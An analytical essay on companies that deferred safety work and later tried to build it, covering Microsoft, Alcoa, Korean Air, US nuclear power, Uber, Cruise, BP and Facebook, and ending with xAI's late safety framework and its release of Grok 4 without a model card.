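In the 1990s, Microsoft had good commercial reasons to leave security for later. Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, explained them in *Why Information Security is Hard*, shortly before the company changed course. Software becomes more valuable as more people use it, and customers find it expensive to switch, so an early lead can become permanent. To win that lead, a company needs outside programmers to write applications for its system, and strict security makes their work harder. Anderson therefore considered the "Microsoft philosophy" of "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3" perfectly rational.

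Microsoft did some security work in these years. *Inside the Secure Windows Initiative* (Howard, 2000) described a central team that trained and advised product groups. But the team was too small to help everyone. In 2001, two self-spreading programs, Code Red and Nimda, attacked Microsoft products, and some customers reconsidered using its web server, according to recollections in Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022).

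On January 15, 2002, Bill Gates, Microsoft's chairman, told all employees that when they had to choose between adding features and fixing security problems, "we need to choose security." The resulting program, Trustworthy Computing, was the company's third security initiative in a year. Cherry (2002), in *Gates Puts Focus on Trustworthy Computing*, considered it more likely to succeed than the first two, partly because it came from the head of the company.

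More than 8,500 Microsoft engineers stopped their normal work for two months to search Windows for security flaws. The security push cost over $100 million, according to InternetNews' *Microsoft Spent $100M on Trustworthy Computing*. A Microsoft employee told CERIAS, for its article *What security push?*, that responding to a major flaw often cost nearly $1 million. If that figure is right, the push would have had to prevent about 100 such flaws to pay for itself.

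Microsoft then turned this emergency effort into a routine called the Security Development Lifecycle. According to *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (Lipner and Howard, 2005), product teams had to work out during design how someone might attack their software. Later they scanned the code with automated tools and tested it with deliberately malformed input. Two to six months before completion, a central security team that did not report to the product group did a final review.

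The routine became mandatory for most software that connected to the internet or handled sensitive data, and engineers took security training every year. The final review showed executives the remaining risk instead of giving a simple pass or fail, so the security team did not have an automatic veto. Even so, it significantly changed the default settings of Windows Server 2003.

The early results were good. By its own count, Microsoft issued 40 serious security bulletins for Windows 2000 Server in its first 320 days on sale and nine for Windows Server 2003, a fall of 78%. A later comparison in eWeek's *Microsoft Claims Security Win with New Development Rules* gave 62 and 24, a fall of 61%. Bulletins are an imperfect measure because their number depends on how hard people look for flaws, and Lipner and Howard thought it too early for firm conclusions.

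*Musings* (2020), an editorial in the computing magazine ;login:, concluded that Microsoft's 2002 security effort "didn't work" because users still had to install patches constantly, though it acknowledged that the worms had slowed down. James Forshaw, an outside researcher who has studied Windows for two decades, told Microsoft that exploitable flaws had become harder to find but that there were now more places to look.

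### How Microsoft's security slipped

In 2014, Microsoft moved the Trustworthy Computing group into its cloud division and laid off an undisclosed number of its staff. Redmond Channel Partner's *Trustworthy Computing Group Gets Axe in Microsoft Layoffs* (2014) described the group as effectively closed. Scott Charney, who led it, replied in Microsoft's *Looking Forward* (2014) that he had designed the change himself. He argued that security processes built for boxed software released every three years did not suit online services, and that his staff should work more closely with the engineers who ran those services.

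Charney's diagnosis was right, but the new arrangement did not solve the problem. In 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government used a stolen digital key to forge proof that they had logged in to Microsoft's email service. They read the email of more than 500 people at 22 organizations and downloaded about 60,000 messages from the US State Department alone.

The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), a US government inquiry, examines how this happened. Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021, but after a large outage that year it stopped replacing such keys by hand, without having finished a system to replace them automatically. The lapse did no visible harm at first, like the shortcuts in a capability trap. Microsoft also lacked the logs to establish how the hackers had obtained the key.

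The board called Microsoft's security culture "inadequate" and found that the company lacked protections other large cloud companies had. It quoted Gates's memo and concluded that Microsoft had "drifted away from this ethos". The failure was mainly in how Microsoft ran an online service, whereas the 2002 reforms had focused on how it wrote software. A safety practice can therefore become routine in one part of a business without covering the next important product.

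### The second attempt

Microsoft announced its Secure Future Initiative in November 2023, before the board finished its review. After the review, chief executive Satya Nadella told staff to put security first and tied part of senior leaders' pay to security milestones, according to Microsoft's *Prioritizing security above all else*. Every employee's performance review now had to cover security, according to Thurrott's *Microsoft Asks All of Its Employees to Prioritize Security*. Nadella also asked for a 50% cut to one part of his pay, though Fortune (2024) calculated that his total package still rose by more than $30 million.

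By April 2025, Microsoft's security program had used the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working for 11 months, according to the company's *Securing our future* (2025). That is about 22 times the labor of the two-month halt in 2002, though the company had also grown much larger. The board had suggested delaying new features until security improved, but Microsoft did not stop developing its main products this time, according to Thurrott's *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report*.

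Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) lists three objectives that have reached their target, three that are nearly complete and twelve with significant progress. The program had 28 objectives in April 2025, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Announces Host of Security Advancements* (2025), so much of the work was probably still unfinished. Login protection that resists fake websites now covers 99.97% of combinations of users and devices at the company, according to Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026). These figures show that Microsoft has installed many protections, but not how many break-ins they have prevented.

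The program changed leaders in February 2026, when Nadella replaced the security chief, Charlie Bell, with Hayete Gallot, a former Microsoft executive who had moved to Google. Uren (2026) argued in *Microsoft Forgoes Its Secure Future* that Microsoft had put security first only under government pressure, which eased after the Trump administration disbanded the review board. Uren also noted that Nadella's announcement was mostly about selling security products. The July report shows that the work continued under Gallot, but five months is too short to tell whether it will last.

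### Alcoa under Paul O'Neill

Alcoa, the American aluminum producer, had no obvious safety crisis when Paul O'Neill became chief executive in 1987. Its rate of injuries that kept a worker off the job for at least a day was already well below the industry average, and its managers were proud of that. MIT Sloan Management Review (2024), however, describes the company as struggling with both profits and safety.

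O'Neill told them it was not good enough and set a goal of zero injuries at every site. Business unit heads had to tell him about an injury within 24 hours and explain how they would prevent another. To prevent injuries, managers had to understand and control each step of production, which also reduced costs and improved quality.

Alcoa also began sharing the names of injured employees. According to EHS Today's *NSC 2013* (2013), Alcoa's lawyers feared that this would encourage lawsuits, and O'Neill offered to pay any damages personally. In 1996, he dismissed a senior executive who had not reported that fumes had made workers ill at a plant in Mexico. The executive's business results were good, so the dismissal was strong evidence that the rules applied to successful managers too.

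| Date | Alcoa's lost-workday injuries per 100 workers |
|---|---|
| 1987, when O'Neill arrived | 1.86 |
| 1992 | about 0.8 |
| February 2001, just after he left | 0.14 |
| Early 2000s, under Alain Belda | 0.12 |
| 2013, to early October | 0.085 |

The 1987 and 2001 figures come from a speech by O'Neill reported in ISHN, a safety magazine. The 1992 figure is derived from Alcoa's statement that its rate had fallen 85% since that year, to 0.121. The comparable rate for US industry was 1.8 in 2001. Alcoa had nearly 600 fewer of these injuries than in 1992, even though it had 83,628 more employees.

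The improvement continued after O'Neill retired, which is the best evidence that it did not depend on him. He also did not have to replace the whole management. Bill O'Rourke, who helped carry out the changes, spent more than 35 years at Alcoa and later became its vice president for safety and sustainability, according to the Carnegie Council's *The Power of Safety* (2012).

Some of the fall may have other causes. Injury rates also fell across American industry in the 1990s, and a company can lower its lost-workday rate by giving injured people light duties instead of sending them home. But neither explanation is likely to account for a drop of more than 90%. The evidence is weaker for the often-repeated claim that safety made Alcoa rich. Its market value rose from $3 billion in 1986 to $27.5 billion in 2000, but share prices in general rose several-fold over the same period, and Alcoa bought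 other companies.

### Korean Air and its foreign partners

Korean Air grew quickly into an international airline but had many serious accidents. In August 1997, one of its passenger jets hit a hill while approaching Guam, killing 228 of the 254 people on board. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the captain had mishandled the approach and that the first officer and flight engineer had failed to monitor and challenge him. It listed the airline's inadequate pilot training as a contributing cause. Two of the airline's cargo planes crashed in 1999, one in Shanghai in April and one near London in December, killing another 12 people, including five on the ground.

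Outsiders penalized Korean Air for these failures. After the Shanghai crash, Delta Air Lines suspended an agreement to sell seats on Korean Air flights, and the US Army barred its personnel in South Korea from flying with the airline. South Korea's president, Kim Dae-jung, publicly criticized its management. The founder resigned as chairman, and his son Cho Yang-ho succeeded him and stayed for almost twenty years. In 2001, the US Federal Aviation Administration downgraded its rating of South Korea's own safety oversight, which stopped Korean airlines from adding US routes for several months.

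Korean Air got help from some of the same outsiders. In 2000, it hired David Greenberg, a retired Delta executive, to run flight operations. A Boeing subsidiary took over much of its pilot training and testing, so the people who judged pilots no longer owed deference to senior captains. Crews had to improve their English, the language of international air traffic control, and copilots practiced speaking up when a captain made a mistake. Delta later restored its partnership with the airline, which rewarded it commercially for improving.

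Korean Air had no fatal accident from the end of 1999 through 2024. Luck alone is unlikely to explain this. If the airline had still averaged one fatal accident every five years, its chance of avoiding one for 25 years would have been less than 1%. But flying became safer worldwide in that time, partly because new cockpit equipment warns pilots when they are too close to the ground, so the airline's own reforms do not explain all of the improvement.

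Some of the old deference to rank remained. In 2014, Cho's daughter, a vice president of the airline, made a plane in New York return to the gate to remove the head of the cabin crew after a dispute about how a flight attendant had served her nuts. The incident did not endanger the flight, but it showed that a member of the owning family could still overrule a crew.

### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

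In March 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted after a valve stuck open and the operators misread what was happening. Little radiation escaped, but the reactor was ruined, and the cleanup took 14 years and about $1 billion. A presidential commission blamed the widespread belief that nuclear plants were already safe enough and told the industry to set and enforce its own standards.

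By the end of the year, the companies that owned nuclear plants had created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and all of them joined. They knew that another accident anywhere could turn the public against every plant. INPO has its own staff and a budget funded by its members. About every two years, it sends each plant a team that includes experienced people from other companies. The team watches the work and compares it with the best in the industry.

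INPO grades each plant and keeps the detailed reports confidential. When members' chief executives meet, they learn how their plants compare, so a poor performer is embarrassed in front of its peers. The industry's mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, requires INPO membership and considers the grades when it sets premiums. Responsible Care had no comparable inspections or penalties in the years King and Lenox studied.

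At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, peer pressure from INPO was much more effective once the federal regulator had acted. INPO had criticized the plant for years with little effect. In 1987, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president, Zack Pate, then sent the owner's board a severe letter about the company's management, and its top two executives soon left.

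American reactors became more reliable between 1980 and 2000. Unplanned automatic shutdowns at a typical reactor fell from about seven a year to fewer than one, and plants' output rose from less than 60% of the maximum possible to nearly 90%. Frequent shutdowns cost money and put stress on safety equipment, so changes that made plants safer often made them more profitable too.

The system has also missed serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. INPO's visiting teams had not detected the damage, which developed over several years. INPO responded by publishing principles for a strong safety culture. Its evaluations continue more than four decades after the accident that prompted them.

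### The four tests

The cases look different when judged by the four tests of an entrenched practice.

| Case | Changed decisions | Own staff and budget | Authority to overrule | Survived new leaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft from 2002 | Yes, it halted Windows work | Yes, but reorganized in 2014 | Partly, since executives had the final say | Partly; the process lasted better than the priority |
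| Microsoft from 2023 | Yes, but without a general halt | Yes | Unclear from outside | Too early to judge |
| Alcoa | Yes, it redesigned production | Yes | Yes, O'Neill dismissed an executive | Yes |
| Korean Air | Yes, it rebuilt pilot training | Yes, with outside trainers | Partly, given the 2014 incident | Mostly; one chairman stayed until 2019 |
| US nuclear plants | Yes | Yes, through INPO | Yes, but mainly through the regulator | Yes |

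Alcoa and the nuclear industry do best on the tests. Both measured results constantly and showed them to people who could embarrass a manager. Microsoft's first program shows that passing the tests once doesn't guarantee passing them later. It passed most of them for about a decade, so an observer in 2010 could reasonably have called it entrenched.

### Conditions the cases share

A crisis started the change in every case except Alcoa's, where O'Neill created the urgency himself. But a crisis is not enough, since BP and Uber had crises too. The crises gave leaders a reason to spend money and override objections, but someone had to keep up the pressure after the publicity faded. O'Neill stayed for 13 years and Cho for almost twenty, Pate ran INPO for over a decade, and Gates worked at Microsoft full-time until 2008.

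All these companies also had fairly secure market positions. Most computer users had no practical alternative to Windows, and Alcoa led the world in aluminum. Korean Air was its country's largest airline, and most nuclear plants belonged to local monopolies that could pass many of their costs on to customers. Each could withstand a slow quarter or a late product. An AI company that has just caught up with its competitors lacks this security, so these cases support deferral less than they first appear to.

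In most of the cases, outsiders could penalize a company for neglecting safety, and safety work lasted best where they kept doing so. Nuclear plants still face a regulator, an insurer and visiting inspectors. Customers who depend on Microsoft's products cannot easily leave after a security failure, which may help explain why the company's attention to security drifted. Alcoa is again the exception, since the pressure there came mainly from inside the company.

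The improvement may have had causes other than the reforms. Companies tend to act after an unusually bad period, and some recovery would follow anyway. Technology improved, and regulators became stricter, especially in nuclear power. The companies may also have been better managed than those that never recovered. The evidence that the reforms helped is most convincing at Alcoa, where injuries were numerous enough that chance matters little and the company did far better than the rest of industry.

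### Which of them chose to wait

Only Microsoft comes close to having deferred safety on purpose. "Get it right by version 3" is a plan to do the work later, although Anderson was describing the company's reputation, not an internal document. But Windows had dominated personal computers for years before 2002, and Microsoft changed course only after attacks began to drive customers away. Alcoa's managers thought their record was good and the nuclear industry believed its plants were safe, so neither was putting safety off on purpose. Korean Air seems to have neglected safety while it expanded, without a clear plan to return to it. These three cases show that late starters can change, but not that a company will keep a promise to invest once it has caught up.

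In every case, the delay harmed or endangered other people. Korean Air's three crashes from 1997 to 1999 killed 240 people. At Alcoa's 1987 injury rate, 10,000 workers would suffer 186 lost-workday injuries a year, compared with 14 at the rate O'Neill reported in 2001. Each year of delay therefore meant about 170 avoidable injuries per 10,000 workers. Three Mile Island caused no known immediate deaths, but the nuclear industry was lucky that the accident was not worse. Microsoft's customers bore much of the cost of the 2001 worms, and the victims of a 2023 hack included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China.

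## Companies where late safety work faded or came too late

Uber's self-driving unit and its competitor Cruise lacked the secure markets that Microsoft and Alcoa had. Both were racing to put driverless taxis on the road, and each set up a strong safety department only after one of its cars had killed or badly injured someone. BP and Facebook were large and profitable when a crisis pushed them to spend heavily on safety, and their reforms ran into different problems. All four companies are well known partly because they failed, so this sample is biased in the opposite direction from the success stories.

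### Uber's race with Waymo

Google began the project that became Waymo in 2009, and Uber started its own self-driving unit in 2015. When Waymo sued Uber over stolen trade secrets, its lawyer told the jury that Uber saw Google's cars as an existential threat and needed to catch up fast, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Theft, trade secrets, a strange request for a private room* (2018). The lawyer also showed a message from Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who had moved from Waymo to Uber, saying they should "take all the shortcuts we can find", according to The Drive's *Uber And Waymo Lawyers Hurl Accusations In Opening Statements*. Waymo's lawyers picked the messages that looked worst, and Levandowski may not have been writing about safety. Uber settled during the trial and denied using Waymo's secrets.

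Uber was far behind Waymo in self-driving. Waymo's cars drove almost 5,600 miles per human intervention in 2017, while Uber's were missing a target of 13 miles per intervention in March 2018, according to New York Times reporting summarized in Jalopnik's *Uber's Autonomous Test Cars Lagged Behind Competitors Before The Arizona Crash*. The two companies drove on different roads and may have counted interventions differently, but those differences could hardly explain a gap of more than 400 to one.

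*At Uber, Troubling Signs Were Rampant Long Before a Fatal Self-Driving Crash* (Morris, 2018) reports that Uber planned to launch a driverless service in Arizona by December 2018. In the autumn of 2017, the company cut the staff in each test car from two people to one, although some employees thought this was unsafe. Uber later told investigators that the change let it run more test cars, and that a new tablet had made the second person's note-taking simple enough for the driver to do.

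Fortune (2018) reported that a few days before the fatal crash, a manager, Robbie Miller, warned executives by email that the cars were routinely in accidents and that the unit needed "a culture rooted in safety".

On March 18, 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's software first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never recognized her as a pedestrian, because its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. With each change it discarded its record of her movements, so it could not predict where she was going.

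Uber's software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact. Engineers had programmed it to wait one second before braking in such cases, to avoid sudden stops for false alarms. They had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking because its radar might interfere with theirs. The only remaining safeguard was the human operator, who was streaming a video on her phone and had spent about a third of the drive looking down. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react.

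The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing one. Uber's unit employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety department or full-time safety manager. The head of operations also managed safety, without any experience in safety management. Supervisors rarely watched the available video of operators at work. They had still caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy in under a year, so managers had good evidence that distraction was a problem.

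Uber disputed that it had put safety second. A spokesman told the New York Times that safety was its "primary concern every step of the way", according to Inverse.

### Why Uber's reform ran out of time

Uber stopped testing on public roads for nine months. When it resumed, each car again carried two people, and a camera alerted both the driver and a supervisor if the driver looked away for several seconds. Volvo's emergency braking stayed on, and the software now kept its record of an object's movements when it reclassified the object. Uber created a separate safety department, hired experienced safety managers to run it, and let any employee ask for testing to stop.

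Uber simulated the Tempe crash with its updated software and found that the car would have braked more than four seconds before the impact. This is weak evidence of general safety, because engineers knew which situation the software had to handle. The NTSB thought the organizational changes might bring the greatest long-term benefit. It recommended that Uber finish building its safety management system, a company-wide process for finding and controlling risks.

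The NTSB eventually gave Uber's response a rating of "Exceeds Recommended Action". Robert Sumwalt, the NTSB's chairman, told Aurora (2021) that only five other highway safety recommendations had earned it since 2010. Aurora is a self-driving company that had bought Uber's unit by then, so it had an interest in publicizing the praise, but the rating came from the investigators who had criticized Uber. The NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* gives April 2024 as the date the recommendation closed, which is hard to reconcile with Sumwalt describing the rating in 2021.

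Uber therefore built a real safety department in under two years, but it gave up most of its speed to do so. By late 2019, its test cars ran only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 miles per hour, down from 45 before the crash. Uber expected to need until 2024 to complete its safety management system. But according to *Uber sells self-driving vehicle unit to Aurora* (Chapman and Hull, 2020), the unit was spending about $500 million a year and would run out of money by the end of 2021. Investors had been urging Uber's chief executive to reconsider the whole project. In December 2020, Uber agreed to hand the unit to Aurora and invest $400 million in the buyer.

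Some of the safety work continued after the sale. According to Transport Topics' *Uber Expands Self-Driving Safety Report After NTSB Slams Culture*, Nat Beuse ran safety at the Uber unit when it published an expanded safety report. He became Aurora's chief safety officer in 2023. A late safety program can therefore outlast the company that paid for it if another company hires its people. But Uber never got the commercial service it had cut corners for.

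### Cruise after it took the lead

General Motors (GM) bought a majority of the startup Cruise in 2016 and eventually put more than $10 billion into it. In February 2022, Cruise became the first company to charge for driverless rides in San Francisco. By that measure it had overtaken Waymo, and a company that was putting off safety work until it caught up would have had to start funding that work then.

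Cruise expanded faster instead. For *In a single night, self-driving startup Cruise went from sizzling startup to cautionary tale*, Mathews (2024) interviewed 11 former employees and contractors. One said the company aimed for $150 million in annual revenue by the end of 2023, and that chief executive Kyle Vogt was deciding at night where to send cars. Another described a constant feeling that GM expected results and that "Waymo is better than us". Some staff evidently still felt pressure to compete with Waymo after Cruise's early launch.

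Some of these former employees said the cars were not ready and that staff had said so at the time. But another said Cruise had tested them thoroughly before the 2022 launch, with billions of simulated miles and tens of thousands of miles with human drivers, and had at first shrunk or stopped the fleet over small problems. Vogt declined to comment. Cruise therefore had real safety practices, but they seem to have had less influence over decisions as the fleet grew.

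On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, concluded that neither a careful human nor better software would necessarily have avoided the second collision. But the Cruise car then mistook the crash for a side impact, after which it was programmed to pull over instead of stopping immediately. It was already in the outermost lane, but because of a map error, it didn't register this and drove on for about 20 feet with the woman trapped underneath. Exponent thought an alert human driver would have noticed the impact and stayed put.

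Cruise's conduct afterward did at least as much damage to the company. The law firm Quinn Emanuel interviewed 88 people and collected more than 205,000 documents for a report that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator. More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise briefed government officials the next day, but the company's representatives did not mention it to the main regulators. They played a video and waited for questions, even though a poor internet connection probably kept some officials from seeing all of it. A paralegal was mainly responsible for preparing Cruise's first two written reports to the federal road safety agency, which also left out the dragging.

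Vogt and the chief operating officer disbanded the crisis team less than 24 hours after the accident. When safety and engineering staff asked whether to ground the fleet, the two executives said the data did not justify it. Three weeks later, California suspended Cruise's permit for driverless cars.

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not find that employees had set out to mislead them. The firm did not assess how safe the cars were. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, also points out that GM, Cruise's owner, was one of the firm's clients and that the report does not cover GM's internal discussions. The report therefore cannot show how far pressure from GM contributed. Cruise accepted all of the findings and stressed that the evidence did not establish an intent to deceive. But in November 2024, Cruise admitted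 in an agreement with federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

GM replaced nearly all of Cruise's management. The new chief safety officer, Steve Kenner, had led automotive safety at Ford and could veto any step in returning cars to the road, even cars with human drivers. Few late safety programs give anyone that much power. But GM also cut Cruise's annual budget by $1 billion, and about 900 employees lost their jobs. They included two remote operators whom Quinn Emanuel had wanted to interview about the accident. A former employee told Mathews that some facts about that night were lost for good.

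In December 2024, GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand, not safety. The accident had made both problems worse, because Cruise had spent most of the previous year off the road or testing with human drivers while Waymo expanded. As at Uber, the reform gave safety staff real authority but came too late to be proven in a full commercial service.

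These two cases are the closest warnings for a company that plans to defer safety. If a company that is already behind has an accident, it must slow down to fix its safety work, which puts it further behind and gives its investors a reason to leave. Waymo shows that the slower approach was commercially possible, although it had Google's money and an early start.

### BP between two explosions

BP had far more money than Uber or Cruise and time to use it. On March 23, 2005, an explosion at its refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers and injured about 170. BP's former refinery in Lima, Ohio, had escaped a capability trap in the 1990s, but BP had not carried the lesson over to Texas City.

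At the urging of the US Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates industrial accidents, BP appointed an independent panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) published its report on the company's five American refineries in January 2007. Its main finding, as Izundu reported, was that BP had cut its rate of personal injuries, such as falls and cuts, and wrongly took this as a sign that its process safety was also acceptable. Process safety is the prevention of fires, explosions and toxic leaks, which depend on things like pressure, corrosion and working alarms.

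Counting injuries worked well at Alcoa because injuries were what the company wanted to prevent, but a refinery manager can reduce falls for years without learning whether a pipe is corroded.

The panel's ten recommendations included better leadership on process safety, more training for refinery managers, and an independent monitor who would report to BP's board for five years. BP agreed to adopt them all, according to The Independent. The panel found no evidence that BP had deliberately skimped on safety to save money, but the Chemical Safety Board blamed "drastic cost-cutting" at Texas City, according to CNNMoney's *Safety panel slams BP over refinery blast* (2007).

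BP did much of what it had promised. It raised its planned spending on the American refineries to an average of $1.7 billion a year and appointed a member of the Baker panel as the monitor. Tony Hayward, who became chief executive in 2007, pledged to focus "like a laser" on safe operations, and BP began introducing a single management system across the company.

BP's safety work at its Texas City refinery appeared incomplete in October 2009, when the federal workplace safety agency proposed a fine of $87 million, then the largest in its history. The agency accused BP of failing to correct hazards it had agreed to fix after the explosion there, and of hundreds of new violations. BP disputed this and said it was keeping to the agreement. It later paid $50.6 million to settle the claims about uncorrected hazards and promised to spend at least $500 million more on safety at the refinery.

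On April 20, 2010, a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig. The explosion killed 11 people and started the largest marine oil spill in history. A few hours earlier, the crew had tested whether the cement at the bottom of the well was holding back oil and gas. The pressure readings showed that it was not, but the crew and BP's supervisors explained them away and carried on.

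Managers from BP and Transocean, the rig's owner, were visiting that day, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury that made someone miss a day of work. Three years earlier, the Baker panel had warned BP against taking reassurance from low injury rates. A presidential commission later traced most of the mistakes to poor management at BP, Transocean and Halliburton, the cement contractor. It also found that BP had focused more on the safety of individual workers than on the safety of the drilling process.

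BP's own investigation concluded that no single action had caused the disaster and that several companies shared responsibility. In 2014, a federal judge found BP grossly negligent and assigned it 67% of the fault, Transocean 30% and Halliburton 3%. BP disagreed and appealed, then settled with the federal government and the Gulf states for more than $18 billion.

BP had promised to become an industry leader in process safety, but five years after Texas City it was still judging one of its most dangerous operations partly by a measure it knew to be misleading. In BP's defense, the Baker panel examined refineries, not offshore drilling, and Transocean's crew ran the rig. The reform may well have made the refineries safer. Microsoft's 2002 security program had left a similar gap in the company's online services.

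### Facebook's large and dependent safety program

Facebook grew for more than a decade before it spent heavily on preventing harm from its products. The spending followed revelations that Russian operatives had used the site to influence the 2016 US presidential election. In November 2017, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg told investors that spending on security would significantly reduce profits, and the company promised to increase its safety and security staff from 10,000 to 20,000 within about a year.

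Facebook exceeded this promise. By 2021, it had 40,000 people working on safety and security, many of them contractors who reviewed posts, and had spent more than $13 billion on this work since 2016. It expected to spend more than $5 billion in 2021, or about 4% of that year's revenue.

In September 2021, the Wall Street Journal began publishing internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, had copied. They showed that much of the safety staff's work had limited influence over the product. The staff could study problems and suggest fixes, but they could not overrule the goal of keeping people engaged. In 2018, for instance, Facebook changed its news feed to favor posts that drew comments and reactions, and its researchers found that this rewarded angry and divisive material. A 2020 memo recorded that Zuckerberg did not want to extend one proposed fix if doing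 so would significantly reduce comments and reactions.

Another program exempted millions of politicians, celebrities and other prominent users from some normal enforcement. Facebook replied that it had designed the program to give difficult cases a second review and was already fixing the flaws its staff had identified.

One estimate in the internal documents was that Facebook took action against as little as 3% to 5% of hate speech. Facebook countered that the better measure was prevalence, the share of all views that go to hateful posts, which it said had fallen by almost half in nine months to 0.05%. Both figures could be right if software pushed most hateful posts down the feed, where few people saw them, without removing them. Prevalence is probably closer to the harm done, though an average can hide a small group of users who see a lot of abuse.

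Haugen also criticized Facebook for breaking up its civic integrity team soon after the 2020 election. The team had worked on elections and political violence. Facebook said it had moved the team's work into a larger department so that other products would benefit. Microsoft had given much the same explanation when it reorganized its security group in 2014.

The largest reversal came in January 2025, shortly before Donald Trump returned to the presidency. Zuckerberg announced that Meta, formerly Facebook, would end its fact-checking program in the United States, loosen its rules on hateful speech, and use automated filters mainly for illegal content and severe harms such as terrorism and child exploitation. He admitted that Meta would "catch less bad stuff" but argued that the old system had removed too many innocent posts. Meta estimated that one or two in every ten removals might have been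 mistakes.

Meta's early figures fit both parts of that account. In the first quarter of 2025, it reported about half as many enforcement mistakes in the United States as in the previous quarter, along with a small rise in the prevalence of bullying. People who consider the old rules censorship would call the change an improvement, but it still shows that the program was not entrenched. Zuckerberg had sponsored the program and controlled a majority of the shareholder votes, so nobody inside the company could stop him when his priorities changed.

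Meta kept working on safety where it was under legal pressure. More than 40 states had sued it by the end of 2023 over harm to children and teenagers, and in 2024 it introduced accounts for teenagers with stricter default settings. In testimony from the lawsuits, made public in 2025, a former head of safety at Instagram, which Meta owns, said that an account could be reported for sex trafficking 16 times before the company suspended it. Meta said this was no longer its policy and that it now removed such accounts immediately.

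In March 2026, a jury in New Mexico found that Meta had misled the public about how safe its services were for children, and ordered it to pay $375 million. A jury in Los Angeles found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case brought by a young woman who said their products had harmed her mental health. Meta rejected both verdicts and said it would appeal. It argues that the plaintiffs relied on selected documents and ignored years of work to protect teenagers. The juries were deciding whether the companies broke the law, not how much influence safety staff had, but the verdicts suggest that even a safety staff of 40,000 does not guarantee that safety work affects how products are designed.

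### How companies learn from accidents and forget

Four cases are too few to show whether this pattern is typical. Management researchers have tested it by following many organizations through accidents and the years afterward, and found evidence of both learning and forgetting.

In a 2009 study of accident records from the 1980s into the 2000s, Peter Madsen found that American coal mines learned from both their own experience and disasters elsewhere how to prevent future disasters. This suggests that a late starter can learn from a catastrophe without causing one. After Uber's crash in Tempe, for example, its competitors could read the NTSB's findings and check their own software for the same faults. But Cruise had five years to study that crash and still handled its own worst accident badly.

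In a study of rocket launches published the following year, Madsen and Vinit Desai found that launch organizations improved more after failures than after successes. What they learned from failures also faded, but more slowly than what they learned from successes. An organization therefore learns less from a long run of successes than its managers may think.

Pamela Haunschild, Francisco Polidoro and David Chandler studied this forgetting more directly in 2015, using data on drug companies. After a serious error, a company focused more on safety. As time passed without another, it drifted back to other goals, such as developing new products, and the risk of a serious error grew. Companies therefore swung between safety and other goals instead of settling on a permanent balance. Managers have many goals and can easily rank a danger that has not appeared recently below a competitor's new product.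 The researchers did not attribute the drift to dishonesty.

Attention to safety fades further when accidents are rare. Suppose an accident doubles a company's attention to safety, and half of the increase disappears every two years. A company that has a serious accident every two years would never lose more than half of the increase before the next one. After ten years without an accident, a company would have only about 3% of it left. Safer companies have fewer accidents to remind them of the danger, so they depend more on rules, budgets and inspectors that stay in place when nobody is worried.

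It may also matter whether a company chooses to act. In a 2004 study of carmakers that sold vehicles in the United States between 1966 and 1999, Haunschild and Mooweon Rhee found that companies learned more from voluntary recalls than from those the government ordered, as measured by how many forced recalls they had later. A forced recall may lead managers to do only what the order requires. The finding can be consistent with the evidence that inspections make workplaces safer, because an inspector can get a particular hazard fixed without changing how managers think about the next one.

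As with the company histories, some of the improvement after an accident may be luck returning to normal, and careful companies may be more likely to recall a product voluntarily. The studies also measure averages, so individual companies such as Alcoa can be exceptions.

The pattern of forgetting safety lessons fits BP and Facebook better than Uber and Cruise. Uber was still expanding its safety reforms when it sold its self-driving unit, and GM closed Cruise's robotaxi business 14 months after the San Francisco accident, too soon for safety practices to have slipped much. Money ran short at both companies before anyone could find out whether the new practices would last.

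## AI companies that built their safety work late

AI companies' safety records cover only a few years, so their reforms have had less time to slip than those at BP or Facebook. But much of the evidence has exact dates, because these companies publish safety frameworks and usually a model card, a report on a new model's abilities and safety tests. xAI, now operating as SpaceXAI, has one of the most detailed records of any late starter. Meta and several Chinese developers started from different positions, so comparing them with xAI helps show whether it is typical.

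### xAI's first claim of parity

In May 2024, xAI and 15 other companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish safety frameworks by February 2025. xAI published a draft on time and said it would update it within three months. It published the finished framework in August 2025, about three months late, according to ailabwatch's review, *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*.

xAI released Grok 4 on July 9, 2025, without a model card, and called it the most powerful AI model in the world. If the company had planned to do more about safety once it caught up, the plan should have started to show by then. Nolan (2025) pointed out in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* that xAI had promised in Seoul to be open about its risk assessments. The company did not answer Nolan's questions about whether a report existed.

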